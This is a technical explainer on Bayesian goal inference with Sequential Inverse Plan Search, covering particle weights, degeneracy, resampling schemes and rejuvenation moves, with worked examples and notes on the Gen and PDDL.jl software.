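| Yellow 2 | right | before move 2: up, up | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Blue 1 | right, right | before move 3 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Blue 2 | up, right, up | none | 0.1 | 0.01 |

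After the first move the weights add up to 3.0. The goal probabilities are

- red: (0.1 + 0.1) / 3.0 = 0.07
- yellow: (0.9 + 0.9) / 3.0 = 0.60
- blue: (0.9 + 0.1) / 3.0 = 0.33

Three particles have a weight of 0.9 and three have 0.1, so the effective sample size is 3.0² / (3 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.01) = 3.66.

On the second move only Yellow 1 and Blue 1 still match. The total falls to 1.74, and the probabilities become

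- red: (0.01 + 0.01) / 1.74 = 0.01
- yellow: (0.81 + 0.09) / 1.74 = 0.52
- blue: (0.81 + 0.01) / 1.74 = 0.47

The effective sample size is now 1.74² / (2 × 0.81² + 0.09² + 3 × 0.01²) = 2.29.

Yellow's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.52 even though the agent did what Yellow 1 predicted. After one move, yellow had two good particles and blue had one. After two moves, each has one, and yellow's small lead comes from Yellow 2, which predicted the first move correctly. With so few particles, much of the difference between the goals depends on which plans the searches happened to produce.

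The filter can also predict the agent's next move, because every particle's plan already includes a next action. Suppose Blue 1's new search returns a plan that goes right again. The particles about to go up (Yellow 1, Yellow 2 and Blue 2) then hold 0.52 of the weight, and those about to go right hold 0.48. The third move should therefore resolve much of the uncertainty about whether the agent wants the yellow gem or the blue one.

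Normalising the weights removes information about how well the particles fit overall. If all six particles had failed to predict the first move, each gem would still have a probability of one third, but the average weight before normalising would be 0.1 instead of the 0.5 in the example. This average estimates the probability of the observations under the whole model, so it is worth recording alongside the goal probabilities.

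### Which particles call the planner

All six particles call the planner at the start because their plans are empty. Yellow 2's first search yields only one action, so it searches again before the second move. Blue 1's plan runs out after two actions, so it searches again before the third. The other four particles read their next action from their existing plans. That makes eight searches up to the third move, compared with 18 if every particle planned afresh before each move.

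No wrong prediction caused a particle to search. In step 4, SIPS checks the plan against the particle's own simulated state, which always matches the plan if every action has a certain outcome. Red 2 is in the wrong place from the first move onwards, but its plan covers that place, so it keeps following it. A particle searches because of an unexpected state only when the simulated world includes chance, such as an action that can fail.

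Searches seem to be fairly rare after the start, judging by the figures Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report. With 30 particles, SIPS examined about 2,100 states per problem in the gem maze. At an average budget of 38 states, that is about 55 searches, including the 30 at the start. Over 20 steps, 30 particles make 600 plan updates, so only about one update in eleven would involve a search. In Block Words, 50 particles examined about 2,500 states, or roughly 66 searches. These are rough estimates, and the true numbers may be higher because a search that reaches its goal stops before using up its budget.

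In the pseudocode, SIPS extends a particle's plan before it updates the weight, and it resamples only at the start of the next pass, so it can run a search for a particle and then discard that particle. The new weight depends only on the state, so an implementer could update the weights and resample first, then extend the plans of the surviving particles. The filter would have the same target and run fewer searches.

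### When a particle leaves the agent's path

Red 2 illustrates how a particle follows its own simulated states. Its second action is a step to the right, like the agent's, but because its first move was down, it lands one row below the agent's path and one column behind, and it loses weight again. Its weight falls further with each observation as long as it stays off the path.

A particle that has diverged from the agent recovers only if it reaches the same state as the agent at the same time. Suppose the agent moves right and then up, and a particle moves up and then right. They are on different squares after one move and on the same square after two, so the particle loses weight once, and from then on it does as well as if it had never left the path. But a particle that follows the correct route one step late loses weight at every observation until the agent pauses or turns back.

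This is a weakness in open spaces. If nothing is in the way, a gem four squares to the right and three squares up can be reached by 35 equally short routes. These routes can be equally good evidence for the gem, yet a particle with the right goal loses weight whenever its route makes the moves in a different order from the agent's. SIPS still works as long as some particle for the true goal stays close to the agent. In a maze, walls and doors help because they leave fewer routes.

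Other goal-inference filters avoid the problem by keeping less in each particle. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), which describes a robot that helps a human operator, each particle is only a goal, weighted by how likely the human's actions are under that goal. The particle has no simulated path for the human to depart from, but without a plan it also can't represent an agent that is consistently carrying out a bad plan.

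*Goal inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (2025) reduces computation by replacing some of the random sampling with a Kalman filter, a set of formulas that corrects an estimate of the agent's position with each measurement. Each particle has its own Kalman filter and keeps the same goal throughout, as in the main loop of SIPS. Its weight still depends on the gap between the observed path and the path it simulates. The particle filter also puts some particles in new random places to cover goals it has missed.

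An observer could also move every SIPS particle to the observed state after each step. A particle's earlier errors would then not carry forward, but its plan would often not cover its new state, so the observer would have to call the planner much more often. Resetting the particles would also weaken the evidence from long detours, which SIPS can explain with a single bad plan.

### How severe the observation noise is

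How much weight a particle loses when it leaves the path depends on the observation noise. With the SIPS settings, a standard deviation of 0.25 for numbers and an error rate of 0.05 for facts, the likelihood is

P(o | s) ∝ exp(−Σ (oⱼ − sⱼ)² / (2 × 0.25²)) · 0.95ᵃ · 0.05ᵇ

The sum runs over the numbers in the state, a is the number of facts on which the particle and the observation agree, and b is the number on which they disagree.

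For positions on a grid, the first term is exp(−8d²), where d is the straight-line distance between the particle and the agent. The penalty is a factor of about 3,000 when the particle is one square away horizontally or vertically, and about nine million when it is one square away diagonally.

Even with a 5 per cent error rate for each fact, a particle can lose almost all its weight after one wrong action, because an action usually changes several facts at once. Suppose the agent in Block Words lifts T from the table and a particle lifts R instead. In the standard description of such a world, the two states disagree on six facts, three for each block: whether the agent holds it, whether it is on the table and whether it has nothing on top. Each mismatch divides the particle's weight by 19, so it ends up with about one part in 47 million of the weight it would otherwise have.

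The values of 0.9 and 0.1 in the six-particle example therefore penalize wrong predictions very mildly. With the actual SIPS noise, the first move would leave yellow at 0.67, blue at 0.33 and red at less than one in ten million. After the second move, yellow and blue would each be at almost exactly 0.5, and red at about six in a thousand trillion. The effective sample size would be 2.0 instead of 2.29. Yellow 2 would have almost no weight, even though it predicted the first move correctly. If the agent then turned toward the red gem, the two old red particles could hardly recover, and the observer would need rejuvenation to create a new red particle.

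The noise setting thus determines how strict the filter is, even when the observer sees the agent perfectly. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.5 would reduce the penalty for being one square away from a factor of about 3,000 to 7.4. More particles would survive small errors, but the filter would take longer to reject wrong plans. Users have reason to try a value above 0.25 if they have only a few particles or if the world has many equally good routes.

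### Software

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues released their implementation as *Plinf.jl*, a Julia package. It uses other packages for the probabilistic model, the particle filter, the description of the world and the planning.

Gen handles the probabilistic part. The user writes the agent model as a program with random choices, and Gen records each particle's choices in a trace. Its documentation page *Particle Filtering and Sequential Monte Carlo* covers functions for starting a filter, adding an observation and resampling. If the user supplies no proposal, Gen extends each trace by running the model, as in the main loop of SIPS. Gen stores unnormalised log weights.

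For more advanced filters, the same page recommends probcomp's *GenParticleFilters.jl*, an extension with several resampling methods, rejuvenation moves and ways to change the number of particles. Its documentation includes a short example that makes a good first exercise. An object stays still for five steps and then starts to oscillate, and a filter with 100 particles infers from noisy positions when the motion begins. The estimated probability of motion is 0.07 at step 5 and 0.95 at step 6.

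PDDL.jl, which Zhi-Xuan (2022) introduced in the MIT master's thesis *PDDL.jl*, reads and simulates the description of the world. Planners come from a separate package, SymbolicPlanners.jl. Users can interpret a PDDL description directly, which makes errors easier to find, or compile it, which makes it orders of magnitude faster according to PDDL.jl's *Architecture Overview*. A particle filter simulates the world so often that compiling is worthwhile once the description works.

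These packages are usable, but the available records show little recent development. The newest release in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of genparticlefilters.jl* is version 0.2.3, which was about two years old when the site compiled its list. That version warns the user when all the weights have fallen to zero. Version 0.2.1 corrected an error in the weights of stratified samples, so earlier versions are best avoided. The project record for JuliaPlanners' *PDDL.jl* shows 23 releases but only one change to the code in the latest year it covers. Zhi-Xuan made 386 of all 392 changes, so the package depends heavily on one person.

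Plinf.jl seems to have a successor, *InversePlanning.jl*, which has an almost identical description and the same examples. Probcomp, the group that hosts Gen on GitHub, created it in October 2023, and its last recorded change dates from April 2025. *CLIPS*, the code for the group's 2024 work on following instructions, uses InversePlanning.jl, which makes that package the better starting point for a new project. The version of Plinf.jl labelled "neurips-2020-experiments" is the one to use for reproducing the 2020 results, because the agent model in the later examples is different.

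In the grid-world script *example.jl*, the simulated agent now has a 0.1 probability of planning again at any step, even if its plan hasn't run out, and a 0.05 probability of departing from its plan. Both changes help particles that would otherwise follow a wrong plan to its end, although the extra planning takes more computation. The search budget has the same shape as before but is one state larger, so it is never zero. The noise on the agent's position is now in whole steps instead of Gaussian, which makes sense on a grid.

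The newer script also divides its 120 particles evenly among three goals. The Block Words script, another *example.jl*, does the same with 50 particles and five words. The 2020 pseudocode draws each particle's goal at random, so the estimate can differ from the prior by chance before the agent has done anything. With 30 particles and three equally likely goals, the initial estimate of each goal's probability is typically off by about nine percentage points. With six particles, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one goal gets none. Dividing the particles evenly avoids both problems and takes no extra computation.

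## Detecting and limiting particle degeneracy

In weight degeneracy, a few particles carry nearly all the weight. Resampling evens out the weights by copying high-weight particles, but the copies share a history, and after several rounds most of the set may descend from a single particle. This is called path degeneracy. In goal inference it can lead to goal loss, in which the last particle for a goal disappears and the observer gives that goal a probability of zero. The agent's later actions can't raise that probability unless a rejuvenation move brings the goal back.

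### Why extending particles can't bring back a goal

In most tracking problems, the filter can recover by itself. If no particle is near a moving car, randomness in the motion model spreads the particles out, and some may reach it. The main loop of SIPS can't recover lost goals this way, because extending a particle changes its state, plan and action but not the goal sampled at the start. A set without red particles stays that way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore added an optional rejuvenation step, which can give a particle a new goal and so restore a goal the filter has lost.

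Statisticians call this the problem of static parameters, which are unknown quantities that never change. *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models* (Kantas, Doucet and colleagues, 2014) reports that standard particle methods fail on such problems. According to *The Extended Parameter Filter* (2013), they fail because each particle draws its parameter values at time 0, and repeated resampling removes all but one set of values, which is very unlikely to be the right one.

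Path degeneracy often does little harm, because most users of a filter only want to know the current state. *Langevin and Hamiltonian based Sequential MCMC for Efficient Bayesian Filtering* (2015) points out that it becomes a problem when they want the whole history. It affects goal inference because the goal belongs to the earliest part of a particle's history, which resampling damages most.

In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Bayesian Computation*, Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra (2007) tracked a moving target for 100 steps from almost noiseless measurements of its direction. Their standard filters, with 1,000 particles, resampled about 45 times on average, and by the end the number of distinct first states among the particles was close to one. If the first state had included a goal, hardly any alternative goals would have survived.

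Inferring a goal is easier in one respect than inferring a continuous parameter, which has infinitely many possible values. With three goals, 30 particles allow ten per goal. This delays the loss of a goal and makes it practical to reserve particles for each one.

The published results suggest that SIPS suffers from degeneracy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran SIPS without rejuvenation on Intrusion Detection, a test in which an agent attacks computer servers and has 20 possible goals. Halfway through, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 87 per cent of cases and gave it an average probability of 0.87. Both figures were unchanged at the three-quarter point. The most likely explanation is that the filter was almost certain of a single goal in nearly every case, and that this goal was wrong in about one case in eight. All of these errors came from paths that the researchers had generated with the same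 agent model that SIPS assumes; for efficient agents, SIPS was always right by the halfway point. With enough particles, a filter should rarely be so confident in a wrong goal when its model of the agent is correct.

### How the six-particle filter loses the red gem

After the second move in the six-particle example, the effective sample size is 2.29, or 38 per cent of the particles. An observer who resamples below one half therefore does so now. The simplest scheme, multinomial resampling, makes six independent draws with chances proportional to weight. The two red particles together hold 0.02 / 1.74 = 0.0115 of the weight, so the probability that no draw picks either of them is

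(1 − 0.0115)⁶ = 0.93

Suppose the draws produce three copies of Yellow 1 and three of Blue 1. All six now have equal weights, so the effective sample size is back at its maximum of 6. But red is gone, and the set contains only two different hypotheses. The effective sample size measures how even the weights are, so it doesn't reflect either loss.

Chopin (2002), in *A sequential particle filter method for static models*, warned that resampling does not protect against degeneracy and "artificially conceals impoverishment". He suggested merging identical particles into one that carries their combined weight before checking the weights. In the example, merging leaves two particles with a weight of 3 each, so the effective sample size is 6² / (3² + 3²) = 2.

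Merging is informative only while the copies are identical. The three copies of Yellow 1 still have two steps up left in their shared plan. When that plan runs out, they search separately. If they choose different routes, the merged figure rises even though no lost goal has regained a particle. An observer should also count the goals that still have a particle and the original particles that still have descendants. The observer can track descendants by numbering each particle at the start and copying the number with the particle. In this example, two of the three goals still have a particle, and two of the six original particles still have descendants.

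The SIPS pseudocode extends plans before it resamples, which makes the resampled copies more alike than they need to be. All three copies of Blue 1 inherit the plan from its latest search. If resampling came first, each copy would run its own search and could find a different route.

### Four resampling schemes

A resampling scheme is unbiased if the expected number of copies of each particle equals N times its normalised weight. Del Moral and Doucet (2002), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*, state this condition, and the four common schemes all satisfy it. Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2005), in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, describe them as follows:

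- Multinomial resampling draws all N particles independently.
- Residual resampling first gives every particle the whole-number part of its expected copies. It then fills the remaining places by random draws in proportion to the leftover fractions.
- Stratified resampling lays the particles end to end on a line, each taking up a length equal to its weight. It cuts the line into N equal sections and picks one random point in each.
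- Systematic resampling picks a random point in the first section only and uses the same position in all the others.

In the example, the expected number of copies is 2.79 each for Yellow 1 and Blue 1, 0.31 for Yellow 2, and 0.03 for each of the other three. The table compares the schemes with the particles in their original order. Yellow had 0.52 of the weight before resampling, and the last column gives the standard deviation of its share of the particles afterward.

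| Scheme | Probability of losing red | Random error in yellow's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 0.933 | 0.20 |
| Residual | 0.932 | 0.12 |
| Stratified | 0.931 | 0.08 |
| Systematic | 0.931 | 0.05 |

The choice of resampling scheme makes almost no difference to whether red survives. The expected number of red copies is 0.069, and the probability of keeping at least one can't exceed that, so every unbiased scheme loses red at least 93 per cent of the time.

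The choice of resampling scheme matters much more for the two leading goals. Multinomial resampling has a 3.4 per cent chance of eliminating yellow or blue altogether, while the other schemes always keep at least two particles for each. Douc and colleagues proved that residual and stratified resampling add less random error than multinomial resampling in general. They also showed that systematic resampling has no such guarantee, although it usually does well in practice.

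Their counter-example can arise in goal inference when an observer assigns starting goals to particles in rotation. Suppose 100 particles alternate between a blue goal and a yellow one, and the yellow particles hold 75 per cent of the weight, divided equally among them. On average, each blue particle should get half a copy and each yellow particle one and a half. Because systematic resampling uses the same position in every section, it either copies every blue particle once or drops them all, with equal probability. The estimated probability of yellow is then either 0.5 or 1, and adding more particles doesn't help.

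Shuffling the particles before resampling avoids the problem. Sorting them by goal is even better, because systematic resampling then gives every goal its expected number of particles, rounded up or down. *On resampling schemes for particle filters with weakly informative observations* (2022) proposes separating the particles of below-average weight from the rest, and reports that this order can improve stratified and systematic resampling. That work concerns observations that change the weights only a little, which are rare in SIPS.

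### When to resample

Resampling adds random error. As Del Moral and Doucet note, an estimate from the resampled particles has a higher variance than one from the weighted particles before resampling. The observer should therefore report goal probabilities before resampling.

Resampling too often can lose goals even when the observations favour none of them. If 30 particles have equal weights and the observer applies multinomial resampling at every step, each round reduces the chance that two randomly chosen particles have different goals by one thirtieth, on average. After 20 rounds, that chance has fallen by about half. The other three schemes avoid this because they copy every particle exactly once when the weights are equal.

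An adaptive threshold prevents unnecessary resampling, since the observer resamples only when the effective sample size is low. Del Moral and colleagues resampled when it fell below half the number of particles. *Langevin and Hamiltonian based Sequential MCMC for Efficient Bayesian Filtering* gives 30 to 60 per cent as a rough guide, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used one quarter for SIPS. These thresholds are conventions, and the best value depends on how often the agent's behaviour overturns earlier evidence.

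With the SIPS threshold, the six-particle filter would not resample after the second move. But if the third move is up, the effective sample size falls to 1.49, just below the threshold of 1.5. Red then holds only 0.2 per cent of the weight, and multinomial resampling removes it with a probability of 0.99. The lower threshold gives red one more move to regain weight, but makes its loss more likely when the filter does resample.

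### Why accurate observations make things worse

Weight degeneracy is most severe when the observer sees the agent clearly. *A critical analysis of resampling strategies for the regularized particle filter* (2017) explains that when the observation noise is small, the weights differ by orders of magnitude depending on how far each particle is from the observation. SIPS simulates each particle's plan without information about what the agent will do, so the particle usually ends up at least slightly off the agent's path.

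In the open room described earlier, 35 equally short routes lead to the gem. If the agent and the particles choose among these routes with equal probability, the chance that none of ten particles with the right goal matches the agent's route is (34/35)¹⁰, or 75 per cent.

A better proposal doesn't necessarily prevent degeneracy, because choosing the next step well often can't correct a particle whose recent steps are already wrong. In the tracking experiment, the standard filters used each new measurement when extending their particles but still resampled about 45 times. A filter that redrew the last ten steps together, including the newest, resampled only 1.3 times on average.

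Adding observation noise to the model reduces the penalties for mismatches, but it also makes the observer give up some of the evidence. Swapping one step right with one step up reduces a particle's weight by a factor of nine million at a standard deviation of 0.25, but only 55 at 0.5 and 2.7 at 1. Suppose the likelihoods in the six-particle example were 0.6 for a match and 0.4 for a mismatch, instead of 0.9 and 0.1. The effective sample size after two moves would be 5.3 out of a possible six, but red would still have a probability of 0.22 although its particles predicted neither move. A particle would need about eleven mismatched moves to lose as much relative weight as it loses in two under the original settings.

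Added noise changes the posterior that the filter approximates, and more particles cannot correct this. Moderate noise is reasonable in open spaces, where the order of a few steps is weak evidence about the goal. It is harder to justify where a single action, such as picking up a key, is the main evidence.

### Keeping particles for every goal

The simplest precaution is to start with the same number of particles for each goal, as the newer scripts from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do. If the goals have unequal prior probabilities, the observer accounts for this in the particles' weights. With six particles, two per goal, and priors of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, each particle starts with a weight of 2.4 for the first goal and 0.3 for the other two. The effective sample size is then about 3 before the agent has moved, so the observer should calculate it separately within each goal when deciding whether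 to resample.

Equal starting numbers don't prevent losses later on. For that, the observer can protect a minimum number of particles per goal by resampling within each goal. If the particles for goal g hold a total normalised weight of W, and n of the new places go to that goal, each new particle receives the weight

w = W / n

In the six-particle example, the observer might allocate one particle to red, three to yellow and two to blue. The red particle gets a weight of 0.0115, each yellow one 0.172 and each blue one 0.236. The effective sample size is 5.0 instead of 6, but resampling leaves the goal probabilities unchanged. The weights must stay unequal because resetting all six to the same value would raise red's probability from 0.01 to 0.17 without any new evidence.

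A protected particle can still be useless if it follows a path the agent never took. Under the actual SIPS noise settings, a red particle that has gone down twice while the agent went right twice has almost no chance of regaining weight. Protection works better if the observer starts with more particles per goal and resamples early within each goal. If two of ten red particles step right with the agent, resampling can then copy them within red's share, even while red as a whole is losing weight. When no red particle has followed the agent, the observer has to give one a new plan through a rejuvenation move.

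For static parameters, statisticians often counter degeneracy by adding a little random noise to each particle's value after resampling. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* warns that this noise can accumulate and greatly overstate the uncertainty. Goals pose a more basic obstacle, because a particle can't move from the red gem to the blue one in a small step.

### A separate filter for each goal

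The observer can go further and run an independent filter for every goal. Particles for different goals then never compete for places, so no goal can disappear. To compare the goals, the observer estimates the evidence for each one, meaning the probability of all the observations if that were the goal:

Ẑ(g) = ∏ₖ Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · P(oₖ | sᵢ)

The sum runs over the particles in the filter for g, and w̃ᵢ is particle i's normalised weight within that filter just before observation k. By Bayes' rule, each goal's probability is proportional to P(g) · Ẑ(g).

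For the yellow filter, the average likelihood is 0.9 on the first move and 0.5 on the second, so its evidence is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The evidence is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 for blue and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for red. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01, the same as before. The two approaches differ once resampling begins, because the joint filter may then lose red while the separate filters keep it.

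This use of the weights has good theoretical support. Del Moral and Doucet report that the estimate for each step is unbiased if the resampling scheme is unbiased, and *Sequential Monte Carlo samplers* (Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra, 2006) lists such ratios among the quantities its methods can compute. *SMC2*, an algorithm for models with unknown parameters, runs a particle filter for each of many sampled parameter values and weights those values by the filters' likelihood estimates. An observer with a short list of goals can run a filter for each goal and weight the goals the same way, without having to sample them.

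Unbiased estimates can still be noisy. If each goal's log evidence has a standard error of 1, the odds between two goals are typically off by a factor of about four. The noise also increases as the state becomes more complex. *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models* (2025) cites an example in which the number of particles must grow exponentially with the number of state variables to keep the log-likelihood error under control. In Block Words, where every block adds several facts to the state, a wrong goal could appear most likely because one of its particles happened to match the agent's moves.

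Separate filters also do more planning than a joint filter because they keep extending plans for every goal, whereas a joint filter plans less for unlikely goals as their particles disappear. The extra planning is small with three gems but considerable with 20 possible attacks on a network.

### Summing out variables exactly

Degeneracy comes from representing hidden variables with a limited number of random samples, so it helps to sample fewer variables. Rao-Blackwellisation sums over some hidden variables exactly and uses particles only for the rest. Doucet, Godsill and Andrieu (2000) describe it as a way to improve particle filters for models with a suitable structure. The goal-inference filter that tracks position with Kalman filters also uses this idea, as does the work of Bui's group on hierarchies of policies. In the formula in Doucet's *Stat 535 C* lecture slides (2006), the likelihood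 of each new observation depends on the earlier observations as well as the sampled variables.

Ideally, SIPS would sum out the goal. Each particle would hold a plan and a probability for every goal, so resampling could never remove a goal. But this requires the probability that an agent with each goal would form exactly that plan, which is very hard to calculate for the noisy A* search.

The search budget is easier to sum out, because a single long search also contains the partial plans for all smaller budgets. Suppose that in one such search the plans from budgets below 30 go right, while those from budgets of 30 or more go left towards a key. With the SIPS settings, the agent has a budget of at least 30 with probability 0.54. An ordinary particle draws one budget and commits itself to one direction. The observer can instead wait for the agent's move and, if it is to the left, multiply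 the particle's weight by

0.54 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.1 = 0.53

using the likelihoods from the six-particle example. The particle then draws a budget in light of the move, which gives it a plan that goes left 91 per cent of the time. In return, the observer has to continue every search to a high limit. A limit of 100 states would be about two and a half times the average budget.

The later agent model from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needs no random draws for plans. With three goals and 33 possible values of β, the observer can list all 99 combinations and update the probability of each one exactly. No goal can then disappear through resampling, although this model handles long detours less well.

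## Restoring lost goals and plans with rejuvenation moves

In a rejuvenation move, the observer proposes a change to an existing particle, then accepts or rejects it at random with a probability that keeps the filter's estimates correct. SIPS has one move that changes a particle's goal, which can bring back the red gem, and another that changes its plan.

Gilks and Berzuini (2001), in *Following a moving target*, added rejuvenation moves to particle filters to counter their progressive degeneration. In their scheme, called resample-move, the observer copies the high-weight particles and then changes the copies using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore a distribution by making repeated random changes to a hypothesis. In goal inference, the scheme's effectiveness is limited by which changes the observer can propose.

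### The Metropolis-Hastings rule

Write x for a particle's current hypothesis, x′ for the proposed one and q(x′ | x) for the probability of proposing x′ from x. The target distribution π is the posterior over complete hypotheses. The observer calculates

r = π(x′) · q(x | x′) / (π(x) · q(x′ | x))

and accepts x′ with probability min(1, r). After a rejection, the particle stays as it was. Any constant in π cancels, so the observer never needs the intractable sum in Bayes' rule. The two q terms compensate for a proposal that favours some hypotheses over others.

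Suppose the posterior is 0.6 for yellow and 0.4 for blue, and 1,000 particles are split 600 to 400. The observer proposes the other goal for every particle. For a yellow particle, r is 0.4 / 0.6, so about 400 of the 600 become blue. For a blue particle, r is 1.5, so all 400 become yellow. Many particles have changed, but the split is still 600 to 400. The same balance holds for every pair of hypotheses, because

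π(x) · q(x′ | x) · min(1, r) = min(π(x) · q(x′ | x), π(x′) · q(x | x′))

and the right-hand side stays the same when x and x′ change places. The expected traffic in one direction therefore equals the traffic in the other, and the target distribution doesn't change.

This is why the observer doesn't change a particle's weight after such a move, as GenParticleFilters.jl's *Particle Rejuvenation* explains. MCMC on its own needs many moves to reach the target from an arbitrary starting point. A particle filter already approximates the target, so even one move per particle is valid, although it may not achieve much.

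### Proposing a different goal

In the SIPS goal move, the observer takes three steps:

1. Propose a goal g′, favouring goals that the planning heuristic places close to the agent's last observed state.
2. Simulate a new history for that goal, from the starting state up to the present.
3. Accept or reject the new goal and its history together.

Write x for the old history of plans, actions and states, x′ for the new one, and o for all the observations so far. The target is proportional to P(g) · P(x | g) · P(o | x), and the observer proposes the new pair with probability Q(g′) · P(x′ | g′). The rule then gives

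r = [P(g′) · P(x′ | g′) · P(o | x′) · Q(g) · P(x | g)] / [P(g) · P(x | g) · P(o | x) · Q(g′) · P(x′ | g′)]

The probabilities of the two histories cancel, because the observer simulated the new one from the agent model itself. What remains is

r = P(g′)/P(g) · Q(g)/Q(g′) · P(o | x′)/P(o | x)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' pseudocode includes the second and third factors but omits the ratio of the priors. The omission makes no difference when all goals have the same prior probability, as they did in the accuracy tests. With unequal priors, repeated goal moves using the printed formula would gradually erase the prior.

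The text and the pseudocode also differ on which goals to propose. The text describes proposing nearby goals more often, but the pseudocode favours distant ones because it applies a softmax to the distances, giving each goal a probability proportional to the exponential of its distance. If red is 5 steps away, blue 7 and yellow 9, the pseudocode as printed proposes yellow 87 per cent of the time and red 2 per cent. Negating the distances swaps those two percentages, which is clearly what was intended.

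The wrong sign would waste moves without biasing the result, since r corrects for any proposal as long as the observer uses the same Q in both places. The strength of the preference is also adjustable. Dividing the distances by 4 before the softmax gives about 0.5 for red, 0.3 for blue and 0.2 for yellow, so the observer still tries the distant goals fairly often. In tasks where distance is a poor guide to the goal, such as Block Words with a whole dictionary of possible words, the observer can use word statistics to propose goals instead.

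### The agent turns left

In the six-particle example, resampling after the second move left three copies of Yellow 1 and three of Blue 1. The agent now moves left. The blue particles predicted that the third move would be right and the yellow particles predicted up, so every particle has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 over the three moves.

Suppose the observer tries a goal move on a blue particle, with proposal probabilities of 0.5 for red and 0.3 for blue, and draws red. The priors are equal, so r is 0.3 / 0.5 times the ratio of the likelihoods. The result depends on how well the simulated red history matches the agent's moves.

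| Moves matched by the red history | Likelihood | r | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

If one particle switches to red, the probability of red rises from zero to one sixth. If the prior were 0.8 for blue and 0.1 for red, a perfect match would give an r of 5.4 / 8, or about 0.68, but the printed formula would still give 5.4.

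The example again uses mild penalties. With the actual SIPS noise, a red history that stays one row below and one column behind the agent would have an r of about 7 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 0.007. The observer therefore has to propose the right goal and also simulate a history that fits, but the simulation doesn't take the agent's moves into account.

Restoring a lost goal becomes harder as the history grows. If a simulated red agent matches each move with probability 0.7, independently of the others, it matches three moves in a row 34 per cent of the time, but twenty in a row only about once in 1,250 attempts. Real plans cover several moves at a time, so the probability of a match falls less regularly than this, but a goal that disappears early still takes more and more attempts to restore. More particles help because each one is another attempt. Suppose the observer tries a goal move on a quarter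 of the particles, proposes red in half of those moves, and has a 20 per cent chance of simulating a perfect match each time it proposes red. One round then has a 14 per cent chance of restoring red through a perfect match with six particles, and a 90 per cent chance with ninety.

The Gen documentation page *Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC)* gives a small example of the same difficulty. Two measurements, 1.0 and 1.3, come either from one shared mean or from two separate means. The default move proposes switching between these explanations by drawing new means from the prior, and in 100 iterations it never switches from one mean to two. A custom move that calculates the new means from the old ones switches back and forth many times.

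A goal move could similarly reuse the part of the history that already matches the agent. The history probabilities would then no longer cancel, so the observer would have to calculate how likely an agent with the new goal is to plan those steps.

### Replanning from where the paths part

In the replanning move, the observer keeps the particle's goal but proposes new plans, actions and states from a time t* onwards. The observer picks t* close to the point where the particle's path diverges from the agent's.

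One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complained that the pseudocode uses Q for several different things and doesn't explain how this move updates the acceptance ratio. Separate letters make it easier to follow. Write T(t* | x) for the probability of picking t*, R for the probability of proposing a particular continuation, and y and y′ for the old and new continuations. Then

r = P(y′)/P(y) · R(y)/R(y′) · T(t* | x′)/T(t* | x) · P(o | x′)/P(o | x)

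where P(y) is the probability of the continuation under the agent model, given the goal and the history before t*.

The pseudocode omits the first factor. Suppose a blue particle has to search for a plan before the third move, and 20 per cent of such searches produce a plan that goes left, towards a key, while 80 per cent produce one that goes right. The agent then goes left, which has probability 0.9 under the left plan and 0.1 under the right plan. The odds of left against right are therefore 0.2 × 0.9 to 0.8 × 0.1, which makes the left plan 69 per cent probable. Without the first factor, repeated moves would settle on 90 per cent, as if the searches produced both plans equally often. If the observer simulates the continuation from the agent model, R equals P and the first two factors cancel, so both could be omitted, but the pseudocode keeps the ratio of the R terms.

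The observer picks a time only *close* to the divergence because of the ratio of the T terms. If the observer always replanned from the exact point of divergence, a successful repair would move that point to a later step or remove it. The reverse move could then never pick the same t*, so r would be zero and the observer would reject every repair. Suppose instead that the observer picks the mismatched step with probability 0.6, and picks each of the three steps with probability 1/3 when the whole path matches. For the blue particle that replans and goes left, the ratio of the T terms is (1/3) / 0.6 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1. If the continuation is simulated from the model, r is the product of these ratios, which is 5, so the observer accepts.

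The agent model also constrains where a new continuation can begin. The 2020 agent never starts a new search in the middle of a valid plan, so a continuation that does so has zero probability, and the observer must go back to the step where the particle last searched. The agent in the newer grid-world script can replan at any step, so this constraint doesn't apply.

Long histories hamper replanning less, because only the new continuation has to match the agent's actions. Replanning can keep a weak goal among the particles if the observer uses it before the goal's last particle is gone. After that, only a goal move can restore the goal.

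### Does the software make the same omissions?

The factors are missing from the printed pseudocode, but that doesn't show that the published results are wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used Gen to calculate r automatically rather than doing it by hand. *Automating Involutive MCMC using Probabilistic and Differentiable Programming* (Cusumano-Towner, Lew and Mansinghka, 2020) describes the method and names the SIPS paper as an example of work that uses it.

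Their method combines the current hypothesis x with the random choices u that the proposal makes. An involution, which is a function that undoes itself when applied twice, turns the pair (x, u) into a new pair (x′, u′). In the goal move, u contains the new goal and history, and the involution swaps them with the old ones. For discrete choices the acceptance ratio is

r = p(x′) · q(u′ | x′) / (p(x) · q(u | x))

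Here p is the probability of everything in the model, including the observations, and q is the probability of the proposal's choices. Continuous choices require another factor to account for how the involution stretches or compresses space. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues prove that this rule leaves the target distribution unchanged.

According to Gen's documentation, the model's part of the ratio for discrete choices is the difference between the full log scores of the new and old hypotheses. Those scores include the goal prior and the probability of every random choice the planner makes. Software that follows the documentation therefore includes both factors that the pseudocode omits.

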